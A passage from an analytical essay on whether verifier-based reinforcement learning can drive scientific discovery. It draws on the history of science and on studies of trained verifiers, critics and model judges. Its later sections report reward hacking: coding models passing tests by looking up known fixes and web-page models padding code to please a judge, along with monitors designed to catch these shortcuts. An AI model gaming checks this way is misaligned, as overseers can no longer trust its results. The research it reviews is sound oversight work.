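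Johannes Kepler replaced circles with ellipses in 1609, and in 1627 he published tables that were far more accurate than any before. The verifier of 1543 would have rewarded his work without any change to its rules. The fixed objective would eventually have favored the right answer, but it would not have rewarded a model for keeping Copernicus's idea during the 66 years before Kepler's ellipses made it more accurate.

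Roberta Raileanu, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, makes a similar point about research in general. According to Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026), she told a conference that nobody in the 1800s could have reached the personal computer by scaling up the abacus. It took the vacuum tube, which its inventors had developed to amplify radio signals. A system that keeps only what raises its current score will tend to discard such intermediate steps.

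Patel gives a better example of a right idea that scored badly. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Most were close, but chlorine was measured at 35.5, and later at 35.46. A verifier that compared Prout's rule with the measured weight of chlorine would have rejected it for about a century. Chemists then learned that natural chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes, atoms that behave alike chemically but differ in weight. About 76% have a weight near 35 and 24% a weight near 37, and $0.76 \times 35 + 0.24 \times 37 = 35.48$. Prout's rule was nearly right for each isotope, but chemists had been testing it against the average weight of the mixture, so in this case someone did have to change the objective.

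### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s the planet Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where to look. Johann Galle found Neptune on 23 September 1846, within a degree of the predicted place. (Le Verrier was less successful with the orbit. He put the planet about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and the true figure is 30.)

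Le Verrier later tried the same approach on Mercury. Its elliptical orbit slowly turns, but faster than the pull of the known planets could explain. In 1859 he proposed that unseen matter lay closer to the Sun, and a country doctor soon reported seeing a planet cross the Sun's face. Astronomers named it Vulcan and looked for it for decades, but nobody confirmed a sighting.

Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 without any planet. In general relativity, an orbit turns on each circuit by an extra

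$$\Delta\phi = \frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a (1-\varepsilon^2)},$$

where $M$ is the Sun's mass, $G$ the gravitational constant, $c$ the speed of light, $a$ half the long axis of the orbit and $\varepsilon$ a measure of how stretched it is. For Mercury this is $5.02 \times 10^{-7}$ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury goes round the Sun about 415 times a century, which gives 43 arcseconds, the amount that astronomers had been unable to explain.

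A model rewarded for predicting Neptune would have learned the wrong lesson for explaining Mercury's orbit. Before anyone checked with a telescope, the proposals for Neptune and Vulcan were hard to tell apart, because they had the same author, relied on the same theory and addressed the same sort of anomaly. Failing to find Vulcan didn't refute Newton's theory of gravity. Patel describes a determined Newtonian who says that the planet is too small for present telescopes, then that cosmic dust hides it, then that a magnetic field has disturbed the satellite sent to look. The story closely follows one that the philosopher Imre Lakatos told in 1970. Each excuse is reasonable before it is tested, and if any had proved true, physicists would have celebrated it as another Neptune.

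Lakatos concluded that scientists should judge a whole research programme over time rather than a single theory. A programme has a core that its members protect, such as Newton's laws, and a surrounding belt of assumptions that they adjust, such as the list of planets. It is progressive if the adjustments lead to predictions of new facts and some of those predictions succeed. It is degenerating if the adjustments only account for facts that other people have already found. He accepted that a degenerating programme could recover, so he gave no rule for when to abandon one. Paul Feyerabend objected that scientists cannot act on a standard with no time limit.

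Designers who wanted to turn Lakatos's test into a reward would have to set a time limit. If they counted successful new predictions within one year, they would correctly accept Neptune and reject Vulcan, but they would also reject Copernicus. His system implied that Venus should show a full set of phases like the Moon's, although he doesn't seem to have announced this as a prediction. Galileo first saw them in 1610, 67 years after Copernicus published. Prout's hypothesis needed about a century. With a limit that long, a model would get almost no rewards to learn from, and defenders of failed theories would keep their funding in the meantime.

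Patel accepts the second drawback. He thinks a society of AI scientists would still need members with odd biases who pursue their favourite programmes for decades, since nobody can tell beforehand which will succeed. He is proposing a way to organise research, and he doesn't explain how to train those members.

### When a science changes its aims

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) is the classic source for the claim that scientists revise their own objective. Kuhn called the theories, model solutions and methods that a field shares its paradigm. He argued that when a paradigm changes, the field's standards usually change too, including which problems matter and what counts as solving them.

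Gravity is one of his examples. Many natural philosophers of the seventeenth century accepted an explanation of motion only if it involved matter pushing on matter. Newton had no such mechanism for gravity, and critics accused him of bringing back the occult qualities of medieval philosophy. His theory worked so well that by the middle of the next century most physicists had stopped asking for a mechanism. Expert judges in 1690 might have marked him down for lacking something that judges in 1760 no longer required. The verifier for planetary positions could have been used on Kepler's theory without any change to its standard, but these judges had to change their minds about what physics should explain.

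Kuhn thought that scientists choose theories using values they share across paradigms, and in a later essay he listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. But these values can conflict, and two competent scientists can weigh them differently. Designers who built a reward from the list would have to fix the weights, which are much of what the scientists are arguing about.

Scientists can accept the same experimental results and still disagree about how to revise their theories. In 1887 Michelson and Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which physicists believed light travelled. Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects shrink in the direction they move, which cancels the expected signal. Einstein later dropped the ether. Both theories initially explained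 the known data about equally well, so a verifier that scored fit to experiments would have rated them about the same. Einstein's theory came to look better because it led to new results, including the equivalence of mass and energy.

The commenter's claim that reinforcement learning needs a fixed objective is too strong. Each update needs a reward, but developers can change the reward between updates. DeepSeek added preference-based rewards late in the training of R1, and the researchers who taught a model to program toy factories switched from partial credit to pass-or-fail. It is difficult to know that a change is an improvement when it looks worse by the old standard.

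### How thermometers came to correct the senses

Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) gives the best-developed account of how a standard can improve on the judgments it was based on. People first judged heat by touch. Early in the seventeenth century they began to use thermoscopes, tubes in which air or a liquid expanded when warmed. A thermoscope had no numerical scale and could show only that one thing was hotter than another. Their only reason to trust it was that it mostly agreed with what they felt.

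Thermoscope readings did not always match touch. If someone keeps one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into a lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope gives one reading for the bowl. People trusted the instrument over their hands here because it made more sense to suppose that the bowl had one temperature and the hands were misleading. They still relied on touch for most other judgments, and nobody would have trusted thermoscopes if they had contradicted touch everywhere.

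To put numbers on the scale, people needed events that always happen at the same temperature. Boiling water was an obvious candidate, but its temperature varies with the air pressure and even with the vessel. The steam above it proved steadier. People could discover this with a thermoscope, which shows that a temperature has changed without measuring it.

Dividing the scale between freezing and boiling was harder. Water expands by about 1.2% between 0 and 50 °C and by 4.3% between 0 and 100 °C. A water thermometer marked in a hundred equal steps would therefore read about $100 \times 1.2/4.3 = 28$ at 50 °C. Mercury and alcohol thermometers give different readings from it and from each other. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, one would have to plot each liquid's volume against the true temperature, which requires a thermometer one already trusts.

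In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He checked whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when details of their construction varied. Mercury thermometers failed at high temperatures because different kinds of glass gave different readings. Air thermometers did much better, even when he filled them to different densities. This ruled out mercury as a rival to air, though it didn't prove that air expands evenly. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat and work to define temperature without reference to any particular substance, which let physicists calculate how far off even an air thermometer was.

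Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. At each stage, people start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build one they judge to be better, and then use the new standard to correct the old one. He contrasts this with iteration in mathematics. To find the square root of 2, one can start with 1.5 and repeatedly replace $x$ with $(x + 2/x)/2$, which gives 1.4167 and then 1.41422, and one can check the result by squaring it. Regnault couldn't check his measurements against the true temperature. He and his successors could show only that their measurements had become more consistent and more precise and covered a wider range.

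A defender of premise 4 can fairly say that people learned something new at every stage. But they learned it using instruments that had met the earlier standard, and they later rejected some of the judgments they had made by that standard. So premise 4 can be true without supporting the ceiling, provided that designers can learn from what they build. A trained model could serve the same purpose as the thermoscope if it agreed with its designers on clear cases and then gave them good reason to doubt their judgment on a few others.

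The analogy depends on agreement that comes from measuring the world. Air thermometers agreed because they all responded to the same heat, but copies of a language model can agree because they learned from the same text. Their agreement is then no better evidence than agreement among auditors who share a misconception about percentages. Getting from thermoscopes to Kelvin also took more than two centuries, and at every step a person decided which standard to revise.

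### Scoring a theory before the verdict

Patel's argument is about big conceptual breakthroughs, and most research is not like that. Even some of the great theories had quick tests. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree, so if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at $9.81/3{,}600 = 0.0027$ metres per second squared. The Moon's distance and the time it takes to orbit give the same figure. Patel mentions this calculation and suggests that Darwin's theory took longer to appear than Newton's partly because it had no comparable test.

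Where no quick test exists, designers could reward simplicity. Djajadikerta describes a formal version, the minimum description length principle, which penalises needless complexity. Roughly, it favours the theory $T$ with the smallest

$$L(T) + L(D \mid T),$$

where the first term is the length of the theory and the second is the length of whatever one must add to recover the data $D$ exactly. AI Feynman, a program that searches for the simplest equation that fits, recovered all 100 test equations from a well-known physics course, while earlier software had found 71. But people had chosen the variables and cleaned the data, and they already knew the equations.

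Favoring simplicity can also lead to the wrong theory. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall noticed that Mercury's orbit would turn at the observed rate if gravity weakened as distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. (A small excess $\delta$ in the power turns an orbit by about $\pi\delta$ per circuit, and $\pi \times 1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ is $5.0 \times 10^{-7}$ radians, the amount needed.) This changes Newton's theory much less than general relativity does. A verifier that scored theories by their fit to Mercury and their length would probably have ranked Hall's above general relativity.

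A broader set of data would have shown that his law was wrong. Under it, the Moon's orbit should also turn by an extra 0.1 arcseconds a month, or about 138 arcseconds a century, and Ernest Brown's work on the Moon's motion ruled that out early in the twentieth century. Breadth is therefore useful to reward, though it couldn't have separated Lorentz's theory from Einstein's at first. Djajadikerta's own cautionary example is J. J. Thomson's "plum pudding" atom, a ball of positive charge with electrons scattered through it, which was wrong even though it was simple and fitted what physicists knew.

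Another option is to withhold recent data and reward theories that predict it. This works for measurements, as it does for election forecasts, but is harder to apply to the choice of research questions. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) proposes to score questions by what scientists in the field went on to do. This has an advantage over asking experts whether an idea is exciting, because the outcome doesn't depend on a rater's opinion at the time. But the score still measures scientists' behaviour, as citations do. In the 1880s, a system like this might have learned to favour questions about the properties of the ether, a concept physicists later abandoned.

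*EurekaBench* (2026) had seven AI agents run long series of experiments in fields such as plasma physics and ice-shelf flow, then propose mechanisms for what they observed. The agents predicted results more accurately than human scientists, but their mechanisms gave much less insight. This fits the worry about fixed objectives, since accuracy is easier to optimise than insight. The study doesn't test RLVR directly, because it compares finished agents and doesn't isolate the effect of their training.

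People have no quick test for a good theory either. Patel concedes that scientists made progress long before the decisive measurements, using a mixture of judgement and heuristics that nobody can fully articulate. So an AI system might be able to do the same without a verifier, perhaps using heuristics absorbed from what scientists have written. But this argument supports AI in general more than RLVR, which needs somebody to supply the reward. Air Street Press reports that Raileanu's stopgap is to have a language model judge what people would find interesting. That model would be a judgement verifier, with the same ceiling as any other.

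### Models that have never read Einstein

According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Graders could check its answer against the known theory, which it couldn't have copied from its training data.

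The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein published special relativity in 1905, and by 1907 he was already treating gravity and acceleration as equivalent. A model trained on text up to 1911 would have to finish an argument Einstein had already begun. It could also check its theory against the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit.

To run the test, developers have to train a new model on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that asking a current model to pretend that it is 1911 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally connected to the question. Michael Hla trained Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, and *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) cites it as a recent attempt at Hassabis's test. The 1900 cutoff is much more demanding than a 1911 one because it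 also removes special relativity. It falls between the Michelson–Morley experiment and Einstein's response.

Keeping later knowledge out is difficult even then. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They filtered out anachronistic documents, yet the model still contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Later text can get in because some old books have modern introductions and libraries record some dates wrongly. To train talkie for conversation, they also had a modern model, Claude, grade its replies.

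*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures such leaks with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The researchers give a model each event with its year and calculate a surprise score, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. Without leaks, events after the model's cutoff should score higher, and the historical models' scores do rise around their cutoff dates. But this measures knowledge of events in general, so a leak of one physics textbook could ruin Hassabis's test without much effect on the average score.

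These models are also weak. Levine and colleagues raise Hassabis's question, but they tested programming. After seeing some examples in Python, talkie could write one-line programs or make small changes to the examples. Its best result was reversing a simple cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus. They also trained a modern model with the same design on web text, and it did better on standard tests, partly because scanning errors garble much of talkie's older training text. It would be no surprise if a model like talkie failed to discover general relativity, and the failure would be very little evidence about stronger models.

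*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* suggests artificial worlds with hidden laws as an alternative. Researchers can make as many as they like, and the answers do not appear in any existing text. The paper adds that if AI systems found simple theories in such worlds, or rediscovered known ones, but made no comparable advance in real physics, the obstacle might lie partly in physics itself. The remaining theories could be too complex or too hard to test.

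Success on Hassabis's test would be strong evidence against premise 3, since the model would have gone beyond the text it learned from. It would bear less on premise 4, because the graders would already accept general relativity and wouldn't need to revise their standards to recognise the answer. Physicists in 1915 had to decide whether curved spacetime was an acceptable explanation.

### Exact rewards and moved supports

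A more modest question is whether a perfect reward teaches a model the law behind the answers. Hage and Buehler (2026), in *BeamPERL*, studied this with a standard engineering problem, finding how much force each of two supports exerts on a loaded beam. If the supports are at $a$ and $b$ and a load $P$ is at $x$, the forces must balance and so must their turning effects, which gives

$$R_a + R_b = P, \qquad R_b = P\,\frac{x-a}{b-a}.$$

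With the supports at the ends of a beam of length $L$, the second equation reduces to $R_b = Px/L$. In one test question, a load of 13 sits at 4.725 on a beam of length 9, so the right support carries $13 \times 4.725/9 = 6.825$ and the left one carries the remaining 6.175. A model that used only this short formula would answer correctly. But if the supports move in to 0.9 and 8.1 and the load hangs from the left tip, the short formula gives 0 for the right support. The correct value is −1.625, so the support has to hold the beam down.

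Hage and Buehler trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 756 questions about beams with one load and a support at each end. They used GRPO, with exact answers from a mathematical solver and a small reward for correct formatting. They then gave the model seven attempts at each of 24 new beams, of which four were like those in training, eight had several loads, and twelve had moved supports. At its best, the model answered 20.8% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, up from 12.5% before training. Within seven attempts, it solved ten of the 24 questions, compared with seven before training.

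That peak came after only 80 to 120 training examples. As training continued to 360, the model kept improving on beams with several loads but got worse on those with moved supports. One beam had supports at 0.9 and 8.1 and a load in the middle, and the model never solved it before training, solved it at the peak, and never solved it at the end. Hage and Buehler conclude that exact rewards taught the model solution templates instead of the equations of equilibrium.

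The published failure doesn't fit that explanation well. With the load at 4.5, the arrangement is symmetrical, so the short formula gives the correct answer, $13 \times 4.5/9 = 6.5$. A model that applied the template would have passed. The final model instead drifted into a mix of several languages while keeping the required format. Its scores on mathematics competitions also fell late in training. That looks more like general damage from training too long than a misapplied formula, although templates may explain some of its other failures.

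Djajadikerta reports a clearer case of a model predicting without learning the underlying law. The model, trained on ten million simulated solar systems, predicted orbits accurately but had learned no representation of gravity, only a patchwork of regularities that gave the right paths. It learned by prediction, not from a verifier, but it shows that a model can give accurate answers without the right theory, whatever the training method.

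The beam experiment is too small to support strong conclusions. *OraclePhys* (2026), a later study of models trained on structural mechanics, points out that it had 24 test instances and no control arm. Hage and Buehler say they chose the beams to cover different situations, not to estimate performance statistically. They also updated only a small set of added parameters, in a model far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. A model of that size may fail to learn equilibrium from rewards because it can barely do the arithmetic, while a larger one could learn it from the same 756 questions or might already know it. And because the solver supplied every correct answer, no result on these beams could show whether a model can help revise the standard used to judge it.

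## Verifiers that improve during training

The solver in the beam experiment scored every answer with the same equations. When the verifier is a trained model, developers can keep training it while the model it scores is learning. Premise 4 of the ceiling argument is that a verifier changes only when its designers learn something new. This premise would be false if further training made a verifier more accurate without teaching its designers anything.

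Training can also make a verifier worse if its verdicts drift from the truth and nothing corrects them. So for any method that trains its verifier, it matters what people supply, what the models add, and what keeps the verdicts accurate.

### Judging an answer and producing one

Many of these methods rely on a model being able to judge answers that it can't reliably produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how this difference arises for simple facts. They made up 150 facts (for example, that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari) and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. During training, they asked the models both to name the cure and to say whether a proposed cure was right.

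The models learned to judge answers before they could produce them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly. One likely reason is that judging an answer takes only a yes or no, while producing one requires getting every word right.

Leading models show the same difference. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time when somebody proposed it, and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If two people propose different scores and one is right, the model accepts only the right one $0.80 \times 0.88 = 70\%$ of the time, and only the wrong one $0.20 \times 0.12 = 2.4\%$ of the time.

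In principle, developers could use such verdicts to make a model more reliable on facts it half remembers. But the verdicts come from the same text as the answers, so training on them can't correct errors in that text. They can also be out of date. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a new answer to an old question, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. The advantage disappears for facts that a model has rarely read about, such as old lottery numbers, because it can neither produce nor judge them.

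### DeepSeekMath-V2

For written proofs, models can lack this advantage altogether. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained to reach correct final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws. Models also tended to declare their own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found mistakes. The DeepSeek team therefore trained a verifier, then a prover, and repeated the cycle.

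A language model wrote proofs for 17,503 contest problems, and mathematicians marked a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. Reinforcement learning then trained the verifier to read a proof, list its faults and predict the mark. If the mathematicians gave $s$ and the verifier predicted $s'$, its reward was $1 - |s' - s|$.

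This reward has a loophole, because a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof a mark of 0 earns full reward even if the faults it lists aren't real. So the mathematicians also marked some of the verifier's criticisms, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the mark. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted marks stayed just as accurate. However, the meta-verifier supplied those quality scores, so part of the gain may come from criticisms that score higher without being better.

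The prover earns the mark that the verifier gives its proof, and it must also assess the proof itself. Its reward is

$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m,$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's mark, $s'$ the mark the prover gives itself, and $m$ the quality of the self-assessment. With $m = 1$ throughout, the rewards are:

| Verifier's mark | Prover claims a perfect proof | Prover agrees with the verifier |
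|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A prover that admits a failure earns more than one that hides it, but it earns most by finding the fault and fixing it.

As the prover improves, its mistakes become subtler and people need longer to mark its proofs. The team therefore has the verifier analyse each new proof many times and the meta-verifier vote on the faults it reports. If the vote confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest mark, the proof gets that mark. If it confirms no faults, the proof gets 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to mathematicians, and trains the next verifier on the remaining labels.

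A verifier can produce labels better than its own single verdicts by repeating its analysis. Suppose each analysis has a one in ten chance of detecting a particular gap. The chance that 64 independent analyses all miss it is $0.9^{64}$, or about 0.1%, and confirming a reported gap is easier than finding it. But if the verifier never detects that kind of gap, 64 analyses are no better than one.

In the last two rounds, automatic labels completely replaced human marks. This counts against premise 4 in its literal form, since the verifier changed although its designers had learned nothing about the proofs it was marking. It is less certain that the verifier also became more accurate. Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they give no figure and don't compare the verifier's accuracy before and after those rounds. The verifier also still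 used the marking scheme that people had written. It may have come to apply that scheme more reliably, but it had no way to improve it.

Mathematicians graded the model's most impressive results. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of the six from the 2024 Chinese Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for another. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human scored 90. These scores depend on a large search as well as on training. The model started with 64 candidate proofs of each problem, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds.

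Other comparisons are weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own verifier scored the answers, which favors a model trained to satisfy that verifier. In one of these comparisons, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems.

### Putting mistakes into sound proofs

Expert marks are expensive, but people can also get labels by damaging proofs already known to be sound. For example, someone can take a proof that divides by $x$ and delete the line showing that $x$ isn't zero. That person knows where the gap is, while a reader would have to check every step to find it. So people can create labels for a task they couldn't do reliably themselves, and so can a model weaker than the one in training.

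One experimenter tried this with 2,000 proofs from the website ProofWiki. GPT-4.1 inserted subtle mistakes, and o4-mini, which is better at mathematics, learned by reinforcement learning to state its confidence that a proof was correct. The experimenter then had o4-mini mark solutions that leading models had written to the 2025 American and international olympiads, and compared its marks with those of professional mathematicians. None of the training problems came from these contests.

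On the American olympiad, the trained o4-mini's total score for six problems differed from the mathematicians' by an average of 5.91 points out of 42. This gap was 46% smaller than before training, and smaller than that of o3, a stronger model from the same company. On the international olympiad, the trained o4-mini again did better than its untrained version, but worse than o3. Using it to pick the best of four o3 attempts at each American problem raised o3's score by 32%, while using the untrained o4-mini lowered it.

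The method didn't seem to work with weaker open models. Two Qwen models and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters all got better at spotting inserted mistakes but barely improved at grading contest solutions. The largest gain on the American olympiad was 1.8%. Limited training may partly explain this, since each open model trained for only 55 steps. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports another failure, with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained on multiplications and sudokus in which a fifth of the worked solutions contained inserted errors followed by corrections, but did not learn to correct themselves. Self-correction is a different skill from grading someone else's proof, so the two results don't contradict each other.

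The labels are correct if the original proof is sound and the change breaks it, but GPT-4.1 could make a change that leaves the proof sound. A bigger worry is that inserted mistakes may differ from those a prover makes when a verifier is scoring it. The trained o4-mini graded solutions from stronger models less accurately than those from weaker ones, and it overrated solutions from OpenAI's models, especially its own. Nobody trained a prover against it, so the experiment can't show how long it would have resisted one.

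### A critic that looks for the likeliest fault

Another way to make limited reliable checking go further is to check where a mistake is most likely. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), short for reinforcement learning with adversarial critic, does this with two models. One writes a text or program. The other, the critic, names the single fault it predicts is most likely, such as a wrong birth year or an input that would crash the program. An outside validator then checks whether the fault is real. The critic earns the reward if it is, and the writer earns it if not.

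The method works because an answer that must meet many requirements is only as good as the worst one. Let $R(a, c)$ be 1 if the answer $a$ meets requirement $c$ and 0 otherwise. The answer meets all of them exactly when the smallest of these values is 1. Nobody can check every possible input to a program, so the critic learns to find the smallest value while the writer learns to raise it:

$$\max_{\text{writer}} \; \min_{\text{critic}} \; \mathbb{E}\,[R(a, c)].$$

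For factual text, the models wrote short biographies and the validator compared the disputed fact with Wikipedia. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, writing eight sentences per person, gave these results:

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | |
| Fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
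| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC did slightly better than checking every fact, with less than a fifth as many checks. The gain was smaller in programming, where RLAC raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 50.8 to 53.2. Training on a full set of tests gave 52.3, and training on a fixed reward model gave 49.1. RLAC ran about 192,000 test cases during training, while training on the full set ran 7.86 million.

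Wu and colleagues also froze the critic to see whether it had to keep learning. In the programming experiment, the share of the frozen critic's proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% within three rounds, while a critic that kept training stayed above 39%. In a biography experiment with a smaller model, the writer trained against a frozen critic had a marginally higher share of correct facts than the one trained against a learning critic, 82.5% against 81.7%, but it achieved this by saying less. It stated fewer correct facts than before training, while the writer with the learning critic stated more.

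So the critic improves although its designers learn nothing about birth years, but the validator doesn't change. People supply Wikipedia and a program to consult it, and the critic learns where to look, but every verdict still depends on Wikipedia's content. A writer would therefore be penalized for giving the correct fact where Wikipedia has a mistake.

### Whether any fixed reward can last

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves. Every verifier is a proxy for what people intend, and people often can't fully say what they intend until they see something go wrong. A stronger model finds more cases where the proxy and the intention differ.

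The team's best evidence comes from fixing bugs in real software, with unit tests as the verifier. Models could pass the tests by looking up the original fix instead of working it out. The team trained one version on the tests alone. They trained another with a monitor that read the log of each attempt and penalised such shortcuts. Averaged over three benchmarks, the results were:

| | Tests only | Tests and monitor |
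|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The first model is better if only the tests count. Late in its training, the share of attempts that passed stayed high, but the share that passed without a shortcut fell sharply. The monitor also changed during training. After each stretch, another model searched recent attempts for new shortcuts and added the recurring ones to the list. The monitor both set the penalties and counted the shortcuts, which weakens the comparison because a shortcut it missed would have counted as an ordinary pass.

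In a second example, models that wrote web pages learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code when the judge was given only source code and screenshots. Training with a judge that clicked through the page in a real browser led to better results on test problems, and the code stayed about the same length.

The team's remedy is to keep rebuilding the verifier as the model improves. For whole software projects, they use an evaluator model that turns the specification into a checklist and writes its own tests. Early versions graded code without running it, and sometimes repaired the code before grading it. With better instructions, the evaluator picked the best of up to four programs 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9%, but a longer set of rules lowered this to 59.6%. The evaluator's practical benefit was small. A model trained on examples the evaluator had selected scored 23.5,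 compared with 21.6 for one trained on the same number of random examples. Training on all the examples, about twice as many, gave 24.8.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, also concludes that checking what an agent did is often a bigger obstacle than the agent's ability. This seems right for open-ended work, but the Qwen team's claim is too strong as a law about all rewards. They support it with Rice's theorem, roughly the result that no algorithm can decide any interesting question about behaviour for every program. But a verifier can reject anything without a proof, as Lean does, and if the checker is sound and the statement carefully vetted, a stronger prover has nothing to exploit. The team could answer that the formal statement is itself a proxy for what somebody wanted to know. That is a fair point about most software, where nobody can write such a statement.

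### The regress

If a model keeps the monitor up to date, something has to check whether that model's additions are right. The same problem arises in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, where the verifier judges the prover and the meta-verifier judges the verifier. Adding another model to check the meta-verifier would not solve it, because the new model's judgments would need checking too.

More judges would still help if they made different mistakes, but language models appear to share many of theirs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models with the same developer or architecture. So replacing weak judges with strong ones may reduce the number of errors but increase the share that the judges have in common.

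Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured what this does to a vote. Among ten language-model judges, the average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.21. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, a standard formula for the number of independent judges they are worth is

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5.$$

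A hundred such judges would be equivalent to about 4.6 independent judges, and no number of them would be equivalent to more than $1/0.21$, or about 4.8. In up to 28% of the comparisons between systems, the difference was significant when the vote ignored the judges' shared errors but not after correcting for them.

Using a different type of model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with judges called decision models, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. An "error" here is a disagreement with human raters, who also disagreed with each other on some items, so a few of these errors may be the raters' own. Share prices don't have that ambiguity because people can look them up. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each right about them more than 90% of the time, but Davidson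 and colleagues found that their errors coincided at over twice the rate expected by chance.

The risk is probably greater in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, because it initialises each prover with the parameters of the verifier that will grade its proofs. If neither model detects a certain kind of gap in a proof, the prover can leave the gap in, and the verifier will accept the proof even after repeated checks.

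### How much outside checking is enough

The usual reply is that the chain of judges can end in an imperfect one, as long as occasional checks against something outside the models, such as a proof, an outcome or an expert's review, correct their drift. People improved thermometers in a similar way, without having a perfect one for comparison.

Some contact with the validator is necessary. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, below the untrained model's 61.9%. RLAC used the validator often, making 76,800 calls for the biographies of 120 people, or 640 per person. A program can easily make that many checks against Wikipedia, but if each check took an expert an hour, the same training would need about 38 years of full-time work.

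Audits need far fewer checks, because they only have to detect whether something is going wrong. If 1% of the answers a verifier accepts contain the same mistake, an expert who reviews 299 randomly chosen accepted answers has a 95% chance of seeing it. If the mistake earns rewards, training will make it more common and easier to find. In the Qwen team's model without a monitor, 28.6% of attempts passed by a shortcut, so a random sample of ten attempts would have included one about 97% of the time. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the accuracy of judges on a panel and find the mistakes they share.

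This works only if the auditor can recognise the mistake. Experts can often confirm a fault they would have missed themselves, as the mathematicians did when they marked the verifier's criticisms, so a verifier can improve beyond what its auditors would have said unaided. But auditors can't correct a misconception they share with the verifier, however many checks they make, as with the recurring errors in an answer key. A proof checker or a measurement can show that everyone involved is wrong. Premise 4 is therefore weakest where the verifier is tested against such a check, because the result can correct the verifier before its designers know about it.

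Outside checks can also come from ordinary use. *The Verification Horizon* describes training on Alibaba engineers' replies to a coding assistant, drawn from more than 500,000 exchanges. Excluding the opening requests, about 20% of the replies were negative and 3.5% were positive. A model that learned from these reactions solved 59.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for one that imitated the same conversations without using the reactions. However, another model had to interpret the replies, so mistakes in interpreting them could also affect the training.

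At the other extreme, some researchers try to do without people altogether. In R-Zero, a model sets its own questions, answers them, and learns only from its own judgments of the answers. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a little human guidance to such training to try to keep the model's ideas from drifting and its questions from becoming too alike. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that language tasks often lack anything like a board game's rules for judging the result, and calls fully self-driven improvement of language models an open direction.
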